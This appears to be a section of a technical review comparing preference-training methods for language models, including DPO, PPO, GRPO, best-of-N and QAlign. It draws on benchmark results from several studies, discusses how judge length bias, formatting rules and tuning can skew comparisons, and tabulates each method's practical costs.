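In many side-by-side comparisons of these methods, the winner has changed with the task, the data and how carefully each method was set up. The original DPO experiments, published by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, favoured DPO. When GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, DPO's won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. People who saw summaries from both methods chose DPO's 58% of the time. In dialogue, DPO did about as well as best-of-128, but Rafailov and colleagues had no strong PPO model to compare it with, because the public one they tried was no better than the base model.

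A lead of four points could come from a poorly tuned opponent, and PPO has many more settings to get wrong than DPO.

### What tuning did for PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started with a standard PPO implementation and made three changes, one on top of another:

- Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the scale of the rewards no longer sets the size of the update.
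- Larger batches average out more of the noise in the gradient. The original batch size was 64.
- A moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty holds it back less as training goes on.

They tested each version on chat with Llama 2 7B, and on APPS, a set of programming problems, with the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. A reward model not used in training scored the chat responses. The APPS scores are the share of problems solved at least once in five attempts.

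| Version | Chat score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Standard PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The changes to PPO's settings determined whether it improved or seriously hurt performance on code, but they hardly mattered on chat. Even standard PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611 on chat. Bad settings can therefore explain why PPO sometimes fails, but not why it beat DPO on chat in this study.

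Fresh samples explain more of that lead. Iterative DPO scored 0.678, closing about 63% of the gap, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that online training beats offline training with the same loss. The gap also looked smaller when GPT-4 was the judge. PPO beat DPO in 42% of those comparisons, lost in 30% and tied in the rest. If ties count as half a win, PPO won 56% against DPO and 54% against iterative DPO.

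Data preparation made a larger difference than that. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for both helpfulness and safety. DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time, against 99.5% for PPO. Supervised training on safe responses beforehand raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the answers much less helpful. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%. These changes raised the safety rate by more than 40 points without changing the loss function. PPO's answers were still much more helpful than those of the safest DPO models.

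### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed one part of preference training at a time to find out which matters most. They first trained Tülu 2 13B, an open instruction-tuned model, with DPO on 14 preference datasets. They then compared DPO with PPO on the same data, and finally varied PPO's reward model and training prompts.

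| What changed | Largest gains |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Up to 8 points on instruction following and truthfulness |
| PPO instead of DPO | Up to 2.5 points on mathematics and 1.2 on general tasks, 0.7 on average |
| Larger reward model | Up to 5 points on mathematics, little elsewhere |
| Extra prompts for PPO | Smallest overall |

Data mattered most, although the maximum gains somewhat exaggerate its lead, because comparing 14 datasets is more likely to produce one large difference than comparing two algorithms. PPO's average gain of 0.7 points is still small, especially since PPO also needs a reward model and a critic. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter by one of the study's authors, similarly reports that results usually vary less between algorithms than between popular datasets.

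The same experiments separated best-of-N from PPO. Better reward models clearly improved best-of-16 selection, but outside mathematics PPO gained little from them.

Changing the details of the DPO loss seems to matter even less. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 20 versions of DPO, five times each, and tested them on GSM8K. Two variants beat the original by about four points, but no version was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Li puts the effect of the loss function at about one point, but the experiment couldn't have measured an effect that small. Ordinary DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so with five runs a variant would need a true lead of more than five points to pass the test reliably.

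### Problems with checkable answers

Most comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use GRPO, on mathematics or code. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Replacing PPO with GRPO alone changes little. *AgentArk* (2026) used both algorithms with the same reward model, and the resulting accuracies never differed by more than 0.7 points.

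Reinforcement learning should do best here because there is so little reward error to exploit. In an early test on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Xu and colleagues had each model write 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on public tests and submitted ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the supervised model, 3.2% for iterative DPO and none for DPO, which wrote meaningless fragments. But PPO didn't help a 7B model on introductory APPS problems, where it scored 29.4%, just below the supervised model's 30.0%.

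DPO can do much better on code than this. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained an 8B model on LeetCode problems and measured the average share of tests its programs passed. DPO raised that share from 20.9% to 30.2%, while supervised training on correct programs lowered it to 18.8%. Their own method, QRPO, did best at 32.7%. It uses a response's reward quantile as its reward, which gives the normalizing constant Z the exact value β·(exp(1/β) − 1). QRPO can therefore fit the tilted distribution one response at a time, without a second response to cancel Z. It also keeps the difference between a program that passes nine of ten tests and one that passes two, which DPO loses when both win their comparisons. QRPO led DPO by only 2.5 points, so relying on pairs hurt DPO only modestly in this test.

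In Li's study of a 1.5B model, GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K (58.0% to 49.1%). Both had trained on GSM8K problems. On MATH, which is harder, GRPO led by less than 0.1 points. Li didn't run GRPO on the 3B or 7B models, so the study can't show whether its lead holds for larger models.

GRPO has a clearer advantage over rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that samples many answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared the two on a task that involved filtering and transforming ranges of integers and reporting a single number. Both methods used Qwen3-4B-Base, the same 100 prompts, the same checker and 19,200 sampled answers. To avoid favouring GRPO, Chaudhry tried nine configurations of the simpler method for each set of prompts, and only one of GRPO.

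With prompts of mixed difficulty, GRPO reached 78.8% on new problems. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning reached 69.6%, little better than the untrained model's 67.3%. One reason is that most of the correct answers kept by rejection sampling came from easy prompts. About a third of the prompts were hard, but they provided only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept. GRPO gets no gradient from a prompt whose sampled answers are all correct, so more of its training signal comes from harder prompts.

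Choosing better prompts didn't close the gap. When both methods trained only on the 73 prompts that the base model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Sampling again from the updated model for two further rounds cut that lead by 3.2 points. GRPO draws new samples at each of its 300 steps and also learns from wrong answers, and the experiment can't show which of these accounts for the rest.

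### Best-of-N against trained policies

An early result favoured best-of-N. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. Human judges preferred best-of-64 to the supervised model 68% of the time, while the reinforcement learning model beat the same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. The WebGPT team suggested several reasons, including that 64 attempts let the system visit more websites and that best-of-N needed no hyperparameter tuning. Best-of-64 also used 64 times as much computation per question.

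*Sample, Don't Search* gives the trained model the same number of samples. It introduces QAlign, which samples from an approximation of the tilted distribution without training the policy. QAlign starts with one response, picks a random position in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It accepts the new version with probability

min( 1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · L_old/L_new )

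where L is the response's length. With β = 0.5, the setting for the next experiment, a rewrite of equal length that scores half a point lower has a 37% chance of acceptance. Over many steps, the sequence of responses approaches the tilted distribution. QAlign then returns the most common answer or, for open-ended tasks, the response whose wording overlaps most with the others.

The experiment started from the 8B version of Tülu 3, an open model, before its preference training. The alternative was the same model after DPO. The reward model was trained on the same preference data as DPO, and every method drew 1,024 responses per question.

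| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Voting | Voting weighted by exp(r/β) | QAlign | DPO with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

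Best-of-N came last, behind a plain vote that ignored the reward model. The comparison puts best-of-N at a disadvantage because its accuracy had peaked well before 1,024 samples and it is the only method in the table that doesn't vote. With a reward model made for mathematics, best-of-N temporarily beat QAlign on GSM8K, but then its accuracy fell.

Weighted voting and QAlign both target the tilted distribution, but their average scores differ by eight points. Most of the gap comes from IFEval, a test of instruction following. Weighted voting can only reweight independent samples from the original model, and a few high-scoring samples can dominate the vote.

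QAlign's average is 1.5 points above DPO's, but nearly all of that comes from TruthfulQA. Without TruthfulQA, the lead is 0.3 points, and DPO is very slightly ahead on three of the five benchmarks. So at equal computation per question, sampling from the tilted distribution and training towards it with DPO gave similar results here.

DPO training itself took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. An 8B model needs about 16 billion operations per token, so generating 1,024 responses of 500 tokens each takes about 8 × 10¹⁵. DPO training therefore used about as much compute as generating 1,024 such responses to each of 2,100 questions.

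When a program can check answers at run time, best-of-N is far stronger. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 of Chaudhry's test problems, the untrained model solved 98% of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved 96–97%. Training made the model much more reliable in a single attempt but didn't increase the range of problems it could solve with enough attempts.

### How a comparison can create or hide a gap

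A small bias in a judge can produce a lead as large as those in these studies. Suppose two methods write equally good responses, but one method's response is longer in 80% of comparisons. If the judge automatically picks the longer response a fifth of the time and otherwise picks either response with equal probability, the method with longer responses wins 56% of comparisons, the same as PPO's win rate over DPO in Xu and colleagues' chat test.

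Some training methods also produce a stronger length bias than others. Matrenok and colleagues found a strong length bias in DPO and SimPO policies, even though SimPO divides each log probability by the response's length and its policies wrote shorter responses overall. QRPO and REBEL, which use the reward model's scores directly, didn't show this bias. If longer responses are usually slightly better, preference labels that ignore how much better they are exaggerate the importance of length.

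On problems with checkable answers, length can instead hide a gap. Chaudhry counted any answer that reached a limit of 4,352 tokens as wrong, which could penalize GRPO models more because they wrote longer answers. On the main test, GRPO still led by at least six points when Chaudhry assumed that every cut-off GRPO answer was wrong and every cut-off answer from the other method was right. On a harder test, 47.5% of the answers from GRPO with mixed prompts reached the limit, so its small lead there is weak evidence about how the methods compare.

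Scores also depend on how strictly answers must be formatted. Li's main results accept only answers in an exact format. On the 7B model, SimPO scored 85.8% and supervised training 76.4%, a large change from smaller sizes, where supervised training scored higher. Under a more flexible rule for finding the answer, SimPO scored about 80.9% and supervised training about 80.3%, so almost the entire gap came from formatting. The strict rule also inflates Li's estimate that model size adds about 50 points, since the untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under that rule and 62.9% under the flexible one.

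Giving every method the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used uniform hyperparameters for models from 1.5B to 14B and acknowledges that these may not suit every size. The same setting can also have different effects in different methods. Li ran both DPO and SimPO with β = 0.1, but SimPO's inventors used values of 2 or more because SimPO divides log probabilities by response length, which makes them much smaller in magnitude. The low β could explain much of SimPO's poor performance at 1.5B, where it was the only variant significantly worse than DPO.

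Extra tuning can also give a method a false lead. If 200 settings are equally good but measurement noise gives their scores a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about 2.7 points above average. Chaudhry removed this advantage by choosing settings on one set of problems and reporting results on another.

### What developers choose, and what it costs

Developers can usually combine methods, and Lambert describes how published recipes have grown. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, used supervised training, a reward model and RLHF. Tülu 3 used supervised training, then training on roughly a million preference pairs, then a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1 ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and filtered samples from the resulting model into about 800,000 supervised examples. This filtering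 selects answers much as best-of-N does, but during training. A final round of reinforcement learning used both checkable answers and reward models.

Recent training recipes for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 all train specialist models separately, largely with reinforcement learning. A final model then writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on those responses.

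Reports disagree about whether DPO works better than reinforcement learning. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 says that the team tried PPO but found that DPO took less compute for large models and was better at instruction following. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning has continued to win out despite being harder to set up, though he calls the benefit hard to quantify. Learned rewards also remain in use for chat. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, ends with RLHF for open-ended questions that no program can check, and penalizes overly long responses. When its prompts were more varied, the reward model had trouble scoring responses reliably, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

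The following table compares the methods' practical requirements. A quantilizer's row comes from theory and small experiments outside language.

| Method | Labels needed | Training cost | Cost per query | Main tuning hazards | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least a few thousand pairs for the reward model, or none if a program checks answers | Highest: sampling, scoring and repeated updates | One response | Batch size, advantage scaling, β, KL estimator | Exploits the reward model, loses variety |
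| Best-of-N | The same as RLHF | Reward model only | N responses and N scores | Choice of N | Picks overrated responses when N is large, finds nothing when good ones are very rare |
| Quantilizer | The same as RLHF | Reward model only | At least 1/q responses and scores | Choice of q and of a safe reference model | Returns mediocre responses, or repeats harms in the reference model |
| DPO | Pairs that suit the model, 271,000 for Tülu 3 8B | Low: no sampling or reward model | One response | Learning rate, β, training length, source of pairs | Moves probability to responses outside the data, favours length |

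Training compute depends on the model and the software, but two studies give a sense of scale. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), three passes through the data took about 11 hours for supervised training and 33 hours for DPO on one H100 data-centre GPU, while GRPO ran on four. For Li's 1.5B model, GRPO took about six times as long as supervised training on twice as many GPUs, and used ten times as many GPU-hours as supervised training per point of accuracy gained.
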